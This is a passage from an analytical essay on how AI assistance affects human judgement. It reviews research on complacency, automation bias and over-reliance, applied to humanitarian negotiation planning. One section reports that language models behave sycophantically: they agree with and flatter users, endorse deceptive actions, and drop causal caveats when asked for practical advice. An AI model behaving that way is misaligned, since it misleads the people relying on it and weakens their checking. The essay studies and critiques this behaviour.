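The number of errors that reach the final decision depends on how many the aid makes and how many the planner catches. Suppose an aid gets 10% of its claims wrong and the planner catches 70% of the errors. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are wrong and 30 of those get through. A better aid gets only 4% wrong, but the planner has relaxed and catches 20% of the errors. Now 40 claims are wrong and 32 get through, slightly more than before, even though the aid makes less than half as many errors. To do as well as before, the planner would have to catch at least a quarter of the better aid's errors.

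This does not necessarily mean the planner has done anything wrong. Under the checking rule, a planner should check less when the aid improves. With the earlier figures for *d* and *c*, a planner whose aid is wrong 10% of the time should check every claim that would lose them more than about 6 hours if it were wrong. If the aid is wrong 4% of the time, the threshold rises to about 16 hours. Errors between the two thresholds now go unchecked, and more of them may get through than before, but the planner saves enough time to make up for it. The planner could have kept all the old checks, spent the same time on them and lost less to errors than before, so an optimal planner drops checks only when doing so gives a better result still.

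So the total loss, including the time spent checking, should never rise when an aid improves. If it does, the planner has cut back checking further than the rule allows. A fall from catching 70% of errors to 20% could be sensible if nearly all the missed errors were minor, such as wrong meeting dates, but it would be complacency if they were about red lines.

In a 2022 working paper, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether professionals do worse with a better aid. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés, gave some an algorithm's recommendations, and randomly varied the quality of those recommendations. The recruiters with the better algorithm judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Recruiters with the worse algorithm spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to simply select the candidate it recommended. They also got better at working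 with it over time.

These results came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. This agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's view that expertise does not protect people from complacency. It also suggests that complacency may matter most among experts, because they have the most judgement to contribute and more is lost when they stop using it. This is uncomfortable for organisations, which would normally give the best tool to their best people and expect the two advantages to add up.

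The experiment is strong evidence that better advice can lead to worse decisions, because Dell'Acqua assigned the quality of the advice at random. It is weaker evidence that the recruiters were complacent in the strict sense. Those with the better algorithm also spent less time, and we can't tell whether they spent too little without knowing how much harm a wrong assessment does. It is also a single experiment, with an older kind of aid that gave recommendations on candidates. A current assistant can explain its recommendation and answer questions about it, which could make checking easier or make it feel unnecessary.

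The Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI-written summary above the search results, people clicked on a source cited in it in only 1% of visits. But many searches are for facts like an actor's age, where an error does almost no harm and checking isn't worthwhile under the rule. Some people may also have recognised the answer as correct. The figure shows how seldom people follow a citation when little depends on the answer, but we can't infer from it how often they check when the stakes are high.

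In a survey published in 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people in knowledge-based jobs and asked how much critical thinking each had involved. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. Complacency would produce this pattern, but so would sensible adjustment, if people were confident in the AI mainly on tasks it does well. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of how carefully they had thought, and someone who reads a summary without taking it in may not notice.

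Neither study recorded whether the AI was right, so their results don't show who checked too little and who had no need to check. The stakes in the refugee camp case come closer to warranting checking, and Ma and colleagues found that participants rarely asked the assistant for verification there either.

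## Automation bias: when people follow wrong advice

Automation bias means giving an automated aid's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. It can cause omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow the aid's wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a planner can read meeting minutes that contradict an automated assistant's wrong advice and still follow the advice.

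Suppose the planner asks the assistant which issues a deal has to address, and its list leaves out the neighbouring community's petition. The planner has read the petition but makes an omission error by preparing nothing on it, because the list looks complete. The Commander then raises it in the meeting. Now suppose the assistant reports that the Commander agreed, in his second conversation with the field officer, to let the organisation choose the workers, when the minutes record only that he would think about it. The planner reads the minutes but assumes the assistant has understood the exchange better, and makes a commission error by opening the meeting with thanks to the Commander for a concession he never made.

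In both cases the planner had looked at the right document, so more checking would not have helped. Unlike complacency, which is about whether people look at the information, automation bias is about how they weigh it once they have seen it.

Many experiments mix the two. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, described automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which includes people who never looked at the evidence. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) separate weak automation bias, in which people follow a cue without consulting the evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they have seen that evidence and follow the cue anyway. They acknowledge that weak bias is close to complacency, and argue that following a wrong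 cue is a bias only if the person could reasonably have found and recognised the evidence against it. By that standard, a planner who repeats a false claim has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias if nothing in the fifteen documents contradicts the claim.

### Eighty students and a faulty monitor

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 80 students doing the same simulated flight task, half with a computer aid and half without. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. The aid announced these events and told the students what to do.

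The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The experimenters had warned participants that the aid could make both kinds of mistake. They had also said that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew which source to believe.

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), people with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. People with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time on average, but individuals varied widely. In an experiment with the same design and error rates, described in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, one participant followed none of the six wrong instructions and 23% followed all six.

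The aid was still worth having. The NASA report gives these averages, from which the second row follows by subtraction:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 when it was wrong. If people treated a less accurate aid in the same way, it would stop improving overall performance once it was wrong on about a fifth of events. An organisation that looked only at the total would see a five-point improvement and miss that its staff had become much worse at the twelve events where the aid was wrong and their judgement was most needed.

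The participants were students with little at stake, but professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Although the pilots had just heard a reminder that five other indicators could confirm a fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards, they wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots flying similar scenarios and found that they were also likely to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared. A planner who sincerely recalls that the minutes supported the assistant's claim may be making the same mistake.

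Adding a second person does not necessarily reduce errors. Skitka also tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring, and the pairs made as many errors of both types as the individuals did.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the clinical research in 2012 and proposed measuring automation bias by counting the cases in which a clinician changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice from an automated aid. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report that this rate was between 6% and 11% in the reviewed studies. They also cite a pooled estimate, which they credit to a later review by Lyell and Coiera, that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. If clinicians working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would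 raise that to about 25. Most of this research concerned choices between fixed options, such as whether to prescribe a drug, so it provides little evidence about judgements of degree.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants assessed the same images with an AI's estimate beside them. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test.

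In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, participants moved to the AI's side of the threshold, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases as 7%, but this is a share of all 560 aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate was higher among cases where the participant was first right and the AI was wrong. If, for example, the AI was on the wrong side for five of the 20 images, and participants were first right in 100 of the 140 assessments of those images, wrong advice would have overturned 38% of the right answers.

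Some of the 38 reversals may not have been due to the AI. Pathologists vary a good deal in these estimates, and someone who first said 23% might say 27% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so it is unclear how many answers would have changed anyway. The AI did improve the estimates overall. Without a time limit, the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7, and with a ten-second countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without, but the wrong answers were further from the truth with it (27.8 points, compared with 19.4). Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to be sure of that difference.

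The later analysis of the same data looked at how far the AI's number pulled people towards it. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a planner puts the camp's population at 20,000, the assistant estimates 30,000 and the planner settles on 25,000, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. In the pathology data, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the participant's own first estimate did. Splitting the difference is sensible when the adviser is independent and about as good as you are, so this is not a bias in itself. Participants relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

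*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
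|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap comes from the help that good suggestions gave, but that does not easily explain the last column. Experience reduced the effect, yet the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. These results probably differ from the pathology study's because Dratsch and colleagues measured only the cases where the advice was wrong, and because the radiologists, unlike the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' studies, had not given their own answer first.

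Studies that use simulated advice may overstate the problem, since participants can take a test less seriously than a patient. But *Black Box Warning* cites a study of clinical practice in which clinicians accepted a machine's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary treatment. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a more favourable result, in which forty clinicians reading knee scans improved from 87.2% to 96.4% accuracy with AI. Automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than two scans in 100.

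There is less evidence on language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a current language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases from real admission records. When the model's answer was biased, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse after they read it, and reading the model's reasoning did not help. They rated the biased answers less favourably, so some of them seem to have sensed a problem but been unable to correct for it. The estimates are imprecise, with an odds ratio anywhere between 6 and almost 6,000, so the study shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

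### When experience does not correct the advice

Professionals can keep following bad advice even when they see its results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in July 2026, Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues tested this with doctors and a fictitious disease. An AI labelled each patient as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment, but the labels were meaningless. The treatment worked equally well for everyone in the first experiment and did nothing in the second. The doctors could see which patients recovered, but they still treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and judged the treatment more effective for them. Most did not use the recoveries to override the labels. Viñas told DHInsights, for *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), that this was partly a causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when it does not.

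The illusion can sustain itself. Suppose half of all patients recover whatever the doctor does. A doctor who believes the labels treats 80 of 100 "sensitive" patients and 40 of 100 others, and then sees 40 recoveries after treatment in the first group and 20 in the second. The treatment seems to work twice as well on the sensitive patients. Comparing treated patients with untreated ones would correct this impression, because half of each recovered in both groups. By following the advice, the doctor produced evidence that seemed to support it.

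The same could happen to a planner. If the assistant classes a commander as "motivated by recognition", the planner will mostly offer recognition, so any agreement will follow such an offer. Viñas and colleagues accept that the effect may be weaker in practice, especially in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment. Negotiators also adjust constantly, but they see far fewer comparable cases than doctors do.

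### Mental shortcut or excessive trust

There are two main explanations for automation bias. One is that people accept the aid's output to save the effort of finding and combining the evidence themselves. If so, they should stop making the error once the contrary evidence is in front of them. The other is that people overestimate the aid, so they side with it even against evidence they have seen. In that case, the error should persist, and it should depend on who or what they think is advising them.

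Skitka tested the first prediction with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges showed the second one failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, as the stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied. Each choice scored +1 for the computer or −1 for the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Students chose whichever source was more reliable. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant also produced averages close to zero. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check the other evidence, not because they check it and discount it.

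But the students also learned from the scenarios exactly how reliable each source was, which would correct excessive trust as well as inattention. The result does rule out a preference for computers regardless of their accuracy.

The flight simulation offers better evidence for the shortcut. Participants estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and all of them remembered that the gauges were always accurate. Anyone acting on those beliefs would have followed the gauges whenever the two disagreed. Participants still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, so they probably did not check the gauges. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a similar result from 120 final-year medical students who prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8%, partly because the students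 looked at less of the information that could have exposed it.

Other evidence favours trust as the explanation. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, also described by Jovchevski and colleagues, people judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. These people had already assessed the evidence, so they were not following the advice to avoid that effort.

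In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated, with guidance that supposedly came from a human or an AI. The guidance was right half the time, no better than guessing. Among people who received AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Among those who received human guidance, trust in people was unrelated to performance. This fits the trust explanation, although the researchers used different questionnaires to measure attitudes to AI and trust in people, and assigned neither at random.

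The two explanations probably apply in different conditions. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in earlier work by Skitka and colleagues, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance when all the information was easy to see, but attention mattered more when the information took effort to obtain. Both conditions occur in the camp case. The planner can check whether the donor's rules permit rations for relatives by opening a document, and the danger is that they won't open it. The Commander's real motive is still uncertain after the planner has read everything, so their conclusion depends on how much weight they give the assistant's opinion.

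Two other factors can look like automation bias. In the car and nuclear scenarios, students tended to side with whichever source recommended action. The aid's wrong instructions in the simulator usually called for an action, so a preference for acting may explain some of the 65%. People may also follow an aid to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not find risk-assessment software particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced their professional risk. A planner might find a failed offer easier to explain to headquarters if the assistant had recommended it.

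### Confidence and fluency

Unlike older aids, which gave a label, a number or an alarm, an AI assistant explains its answer in good prose, which gives people more grounds for accepting the answer, whether or not it is right.

How confident an AI sounds affects how often people agree with it. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictitious AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. A wrong answer without such a phrase therefore lacks one of the few cues that might make people pause.

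Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations from language models also made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra text did not make it more accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent prose increases automation bias among clinicians, so this is still uncertain. The concern is reasonable because a colleague who writes clearly about the militia's command structure has usually spent time learning about it, but the same can't be assumed of an AI assistant.

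An assistant may also sound more certain when the user wants to act on its answer. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent language models descriptions of a statistical pattern that was too weak to show cause and effect. The models warned about this in 91.7% to 100% of answers when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when asked for practical advice on the same pattern. After a one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationship, at least 71.4% of each model's answers included the warning, so the models were able to give it.

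In the camp, the field officer might notice that the guards let more trucks through in the weeks after the organisation repaired their shelter. If the planner asks what this shows, the assistant will probably mention that the dry season began in the same weeks. If the planner asks what to offer next, it may recommend more repairs without mentioning the season. Planners nearly always ask the second kind of question. Okumura tested models, not people, and all six scenarios were about businesses adopting AI, so the size of the drop may differ elsewhere.

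### When the assistant agrees

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Okumura cites Sharma and colleagues, who attribute it partly to training on people's ratings, because people tend to rate answers higher when they match what they already think.

In a 2025 preprint, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including in cases that involved deception or manipulation. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This willingness to return is a reason to expect dependence, although it does not show that they cannot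 manage without the assistant. The problem is also difficult to correct through user feedback, because users prefer the behaviour that misleads them. Some developers have written rules against sycophancy.

Sycophancy is hard to classify as over-reliance because the planner seems to be following their own judgement. Suppose they suspect that the Commander mainly wants recognition and ask the assistant whether that is plausible. It agrees and supplies three supporting passages. Measures like Schemmer and colleagues', which count only cases where the person and the aid disagree, would not count this case because the planner's conclusion has not changed. But the planner is now more confident, and may no longer plan to ring the field officer to check.

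The agreement may be worth very little. If the planner thinks their view has a probability *p* of being right, and the adviser agrees with right views at a rate *a* and with wrong views at a rate *b*, then after hearing agreement the probability should be

*p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

This example uses invented rates to compare a frank colleague with an assistant that agrees with almost everything, when each advises a planner who is 60% sure.

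| Adviser | Agrees if the planner is right | Agrees if the planner is wrong | Planner's confidence after agreement | Planner's confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank colleague | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Sycophantic assistant | 95% | 85% | 63% | 33% |

The assistant's agreement should raise the planner's confidence by only three percentage points, to 63%. A planner who treats it like a colleague's agreement will be 80% sure. The assistant's disagreement is nearly as informative as the colleague's, but at these rates the assistant would disagree only 9% of the time.

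This is over-reliance if the planner skips a worthwhile check because the assistant agreed with them. It can end in a commission error if the field officer would have told them that the Commander was afraid of his guards. The planner is unlikely to question an answer that repeats their own suspicion, and the three supporting passages may be accurate. An assistant that looks for evidence of recognition in fifteen documents will usually find some, and it might have found as much evidence of fear if the planner had asked about that instead.

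### Errors that remain after the aid is gone

Wrong advice can continue to affect people who no longer receive it. In 2023, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had volunteers sort images that represented tissue samples in a mock medical diagnosis. Some had help from an AI that made systematic errors on one type of sample. When these volunteers later worked without the AI, they still made the same errors more often than volunteers who had never used it.

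The task was artificial, and the volunteers had no medical expertise to weigh against the aid's advice, so they may reasonably have treated it as a teacher. An experienced negotiator would probably adopt fewer of an assistant's errors, but a new planner who has learned from an assistant that militia commanders want recognition is in much the same position as the volunteers. The result is especially relevant to negotiation because the planner normally goes into the meeting without the assistant. If the assistant was wrong about the Commander, the planner will bring that mistake to the meeting, think of it as their own view, and have no output to check.

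## What AI assistance does to judgement in negotiation planning

An AI assistant affects a negotiator's judgement mainly through preparation. Researchers have studied this in humanitarian negotiation by asking practitioners what help they want, and later measuring what people produce with different kinds of help.

### What negotiators want from an assistant

For *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 experienced negotiators and showed them a video of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, filling in an Iceberg. The negotiators thought such a tool would be mainly useful for getting through long, unstructured documents and suggesting arguments or compromises they might not have thought of. They worried about confidentiality, Western assumptions in the model, and losing the habit of doing their own analysis.

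Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 negotiators for *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* and had another 18 plan real, anonymised cases with AI. This paper and the one with 13 interviewees print many of the same quotations, so most of the 13 are probably among the 14, and the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Each of the 18 negotiators spent about 20 minutes planning one case with ChatGPT, then planned a second case with a tool the researchers had built. The tool summarised the case using two negotiation frameworks, the Iceberg and the Island of Agreements. For each issue, it set out several possible outcomes, ordered by whose bottom line or red line they would cross. When the negotiator picked an outcome, the tool could list its short-term and long-term risks for field staff, local communities and the relationship with the counterpart, but it did not recommend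 a strategy.

In the camp case, such a tool would show two options side by side, rations for the guards' families and rations as wages for the guards. It would mark the wages as crossing the organisation's red line and list what could go wrong with the family rations. The planner would still have to decide whether to offer the family rations.

The negotiators preferred this to being told what to do. One objected to lists of what to "prioritize" and "avoid". This negotiator would accept more risk when more lives were at stake, and less when another solution might still turn up. The interview study's GPT-4 tool for the Island of Agreements produced such lists because its instructions asked for them.

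The negotiators acted less cautiously than they spoke. Ten of the 18 pasted the whole case file into ChatGPT and hoped to get their results in a single exchange. Several said they could tolerate occasional errors because they always check with colleagues and local contacts, and they worried more about novices. That confidence may be justified, but the pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire alert also knew that one message was not enough. Ma and colleagues accept that someone still has to test whether negotiators can avoid over-reliance. The preference for their tool is also only an opinion, since nobody assessed the plans, and everyone used ChatGPT before trying the researchers' tool.

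ChatGPT's mistakes in the co-design study included errors of priority. In a hostage case, it gave too little weight to rescuing the kidnapped workers, and in a case about a student protest, it failed to consider several perspectives. Newer models may well avoid these particular mistakes, but a planner cannot catch an error of priority by checking facts against the documents, since every statement may be accurate.

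Speed is a large part of the attraction. Practitioners could take a week or more to fill in the templates by hand, and GPT-4 did it in seconds. In the interview study, Ma and colleagues argued that the quality was comparable too. They ran the model 30 times on one case, and its Islands of Agreements had an average similarity of 0.93 to the practitioners' version, where 1 is the maximum. But the measure compares the general meaning of two texts, so two analyses of the same dispute in the same format are likely to score high even if one of them is wrong. Listing one of the Commander's disputed claims as an agreed fact might barely lower the score. The 30 versions also closely resembled one another, but the model could have repeated the same error in all of them.

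### An experiment with 800 people

In 2026, Ma and colleagues used the camp case to measure how assistance changes a plan. They analysed the work of 800 adults from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. Each had 15 minutes to prepare as the organisation's negotiator, with one of four interfaces, assigned at random:

- No AI: the fifteen documents and a notepad.
- Chatbot: the documents, a notepad and an assistant that had access to the whole case.
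- Completed sheet: the documents, the assistant and a preparation sheet that AI had already filled in, covering each side's positions and motives, the points of agreement and conflict, and possible deals with their red lines. Claims linked to the passages behind them, and everyone in this group received the same sheet.
- Growing sheet: the same sheet, but empty at first. The system filled it in from the participant's conversation with the assistant, proposed later changes for the participant to accept or reject, and pointed out an area that the conversation had neglected.

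The documents then disappeared, and participants had 17 minutes to answer ten written questions about both sides' aims and red lines, the common ground, the conflicts, a realistic package and its risks. They could still see their notes, their conversation with the assistant and the sheet.

Two frontline negotiators listed 61 points that good answers could cover, and a language model judged which points each participant had covered. Overall coverage is the average percentage of points covered across nine of the ten questions. The researchers did not score the tenth, which asked what to clarify with the Commander, because a good answer depended on the package the participant had proposed.

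| | No AI | Chatbot | Completed sheet | Growing sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 181 | 260 | 206 | 153 |
| Finished, of those assigned | 48.3% | 54.6% | 45.1% | 44.9% |
| Overall coverage | 26.5% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| Own side's red lines | 15.3% | 18.5% | 16.8% | 19.2% |
| Commander's red lines | 15.7% | 13.0% | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| Main conflicts | 27.0% | 28.5% | 35.4% | 37.7% |
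| Issues that the package addressed | 32.4% | 39.1% | 38.1% | 45.3% |
| Risks of the package | 34.5% | 33.9% | 33.7% | 36.9% |
| Feeling that the work was their own (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

Participants with AI covered 3.65 percentage points more than those without (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 6.05). The two groups with a sheet covered 2.36 points more than the chatbot group (0.11 to 4.61). The group with the growing sheet covered 3.19 points more than the group with the completed one, but that difference could be due to chance.

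The gains were small, with people covering roughly 16 of the 61 points without AI and about 18 with it. People using a plain chatbot, the form of AI most negotiators use today, covered only 2.28 more points than people reading unaided. The published averages and spreads imply an interval of about −0.3 to 4.9 for that difference, so the experiment cannot confirm that the chatbot helped.

AI helped participants most with the Commander's objectives, the common ground, the conflicts and the range of issues their package addressed. It made no detectable difference to how well they covered their own side's red lines, and every group found less than a fifth of those points.

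Coverage of the package's risks did not change detectably either. The average difference between people with and without AI was 0.1 points, and the data are compatible with a gain or a loss of about four points. But the packages had become broader. Suppose a planner's offer now covers staff escorts and the neighbouring community as well as the guards' pay. The additions can fail in new ways; for example, the guards might refuse to let the community's workers in. A planner who still thinks of the same number of risks probably misses more of them.

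Participants who used AI also felt less ownership of their preparation, and those with a sheet felt less than those with the chatbot. Yet all four groups felt about equally in control of the process, with averages between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7. People using the growing sheet gave the lowest ownership ratings. They chose the questions and could reject changes to the sheet, but AI wrote most of the content. So an organisation can't assume that planners who direct the assistant will regard the plan as theirs.

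AI did not make the preparation feel easier. People with the completed sheet reported more effort than those with the growing one, probably because they had a long analysis to read as well as the documents.

### What people asked the assistant

Of the people in the chatbot group who used the assistant, 79% asked it to explain or summarise the documents, but only 23% asked it to analyse the Commander, compared with 58% with the growing sheet. Ma and colleagues found that coverage was 2.66 points higher for each additional kind of analysis people used the assistant for. This doesn't prove that the questions improved the plans, because people who think harder about a case may both ask more questions and write better plans.

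Participants sent 2,992 messages, and 72 of them (2.4%) asked the assistant to check, correct, defend or support a claim. Those requests came from only 52 of the 481 people who used the assistant, which is a reason for concern.

But the count leaves out any checks made without sending a message, such as opening the original document or clicking on a citation in the sheet. Those are better checks than asking the assistant, which may defend its own misreading of the minutes. So the 2.4% shows that people rarely challenged the assistant in conversation, but not how much of what it told them they checked. With under 7,000 words to read in 15 minutes, some may also have sensibly spent the time reading.

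### How much weight the scores can bear

Most participants were not professionals, and nearly half had no negotiation experience. The results are therefore more relevant to a new recruit with 15 minutes to plan than to a negotiator who has worked in the region for years. The assistant also ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family with extended reasoning turned off, and a stronger setting might have given better help.

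A more serious limit is that participants kept the AI's output during the test. Those with the completed sheet could look up the Commander's objectives while answering a question about them, and the software let them paste text into the answer screens. The coverage score therefore combines what participants understood with what they could find in their notes. That makes it a suitable measure for a planner writing a brief for headquarters, but a much weaker one for a planner sitting opposite the Commander.

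Unequal completion could also have affected the comparison. Of the 1,712 people who entered the study, fewer than half ended up in the analysis. About 55% of those assigned to the chatbot finished, compared with 45% of those assigned to a sheet. The groups looked similar in age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they may have differed in persistence.

Differences in who finished could explain the advantage of the sheets. For every 100 people assigned to each version, about ten more finished with the chatbot. If those ten would have given up with a sheet, and they scored 18% on average, the remaining chatbot users would have averaged roughly 31%, the same as the people with sheets. A score of 18% was not unusual in the chatbot group, so the benefit of a visible structure is plausible but uncertain.

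Finally, a language model scored the answers. The two negotiators agreed closely on overall scores when they independently marked 100 participants' answers. When the researchers then tested the model on 20 participants, it credited exactly the same points as the negotiators in 46% of answers, although it marked most individual points correctly. Random marking errors would make differences between groups harder to detect without favouring any group. But the grader belongs to the same model family as the assistant, and the published checks do not rule out that it gave more credit to answers phrased in the assistant's style, which would bias the comparison.

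### Whether experience still counts

Participants had rated their negotiation experience on a four-step scale: none, some training, experience through work or volunteering, and frequent negotiation in their job. Without AI, each step up was associated with 2.62 more points of coverage. With AI, that relationship disappeared, and the estimate was negative, at about −1.7 points per step. The two slopes differed by 4.33 points, with an interval from 1.66 to 7.00.

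A novice with AI identified about as much of the case as someone more experienced, which could be good news for a relief organisation that has to send a new recruit to the camp. Ma and colleagues point out that other studies have also found the largest immediate gains among less experienced workers.

It could also mean that experienced people stopped using what they knew. The published slopes suggest that experienced people did not gain from AI, as they would have if novices had caught up while everyone improved. People with AI scored 3.65 points higher on average, but that advantage shrank by 4.33 points with each step of experience, so it would disappear less than one step above the average participant. Nearly half of the participants were on the lowest step, so the average was too low to put the frequent negotiators below that point. If the relationship is a straight line, frequent negotiators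 scored at least two points lower with AI than without it.

That estimate is uncertain. At the lower end of the interval for the slopes, the advantage might persist across the whole scale, and the researchers presented the analysis as exploratory. But other evidence makes the pessimistic reading credible. Experienced participants in the chatbot group did not ask a wider range of analytic questions than novices, and the experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did worse with a better algorithm.

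The scoring may also hide what experience contributes. All 61 points came from the documents, and an assistant given all of them is good at listing what they contain. An experienced negotiator might add that commanders in this region never concede anything before a holiday, or that the field officer tends to exaggerate. Neither would earn a point, so we can't tell from the experiment whether AI displaced this kind of knowledge or left it intact.

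All these results come from single sessions, including the interviews, which recorded what negotiators remembered and expected at one point in time. We can't tell from these results whether experienced planners would learn to combine their own knowledge with the assistant's or come to use their own less and less.

### A coach and a handbook

Participants with AI felt less ownership of their plans, which raises the question of whether ordinary reading material prepares people better. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with reading material for people about to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. Of the 267 participants, 134 used Trucey, an AI coach that the researchers had built on negotiation theory; 66 used ordinary ChatGPT; and 67 read a handbook containing the same theory. All answered questionnaires before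 and after.

The handbook did better than Trucey on two measures. Participants' sense of empowerment, which covers how competent they feel and how much influence they think they have, rose by 0.26 points with the handbook and by 0.04 with either AI. They also rated the handbook easier to use than Trucey (80.5 out of 100, against 74.2). Their belief in their own ability at work also rose most with the handbook, but that difference could be due to chance.

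Trucey's advantage was in reducing fear of the negotiation. Fear fell by 0.19 points with Trucey and by 0.10 with the handbook, but rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT. Duddu and colleagues call the difference between the two AI tools significant, but the reported *t* value of 1.8 falls just short of the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. Willingness to start the negotiation rose by similar amounts in all three groups.

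The researchers also interviewed 15 other people who had tried the tools. They liked the handbook because it was complete and they could review it at their own pace. They found the AI's advice wordy and fragmented, but valued the chance to rehearse an uncomfortable conversation. Handbook readers may have felt better prepared partly because they had to work out for themselves how the theory applied to their own boss, which would fit Bainbridge's point about effortless displays.

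Nobody in the experiment negotiated, though, and people can feel well prepared without being so. A handbook might give a false sense of readiness just as an assistant might. Still, the result shows that interactive help doesn't necessarily leave people feeling more capable than static text does. An organisation that already has a good manual, as humanitarian negotiators do, shouldn't assume that replacing it with a chatbot will help its planners.

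### Six ways an assistant may displace judgement

The evidence on how an assistant could weaken a planner's judgement varies in strength. In this section, "shown" means that an experiment on negotiation preparation found the effect, "indicated" means that practitioners report it or experiments on other tasks found it, and "conjectured" means that it rests on reasoning alone. None of these studies traced any of the six routes below all the way from an assistant's output to a worse decision by a professional.

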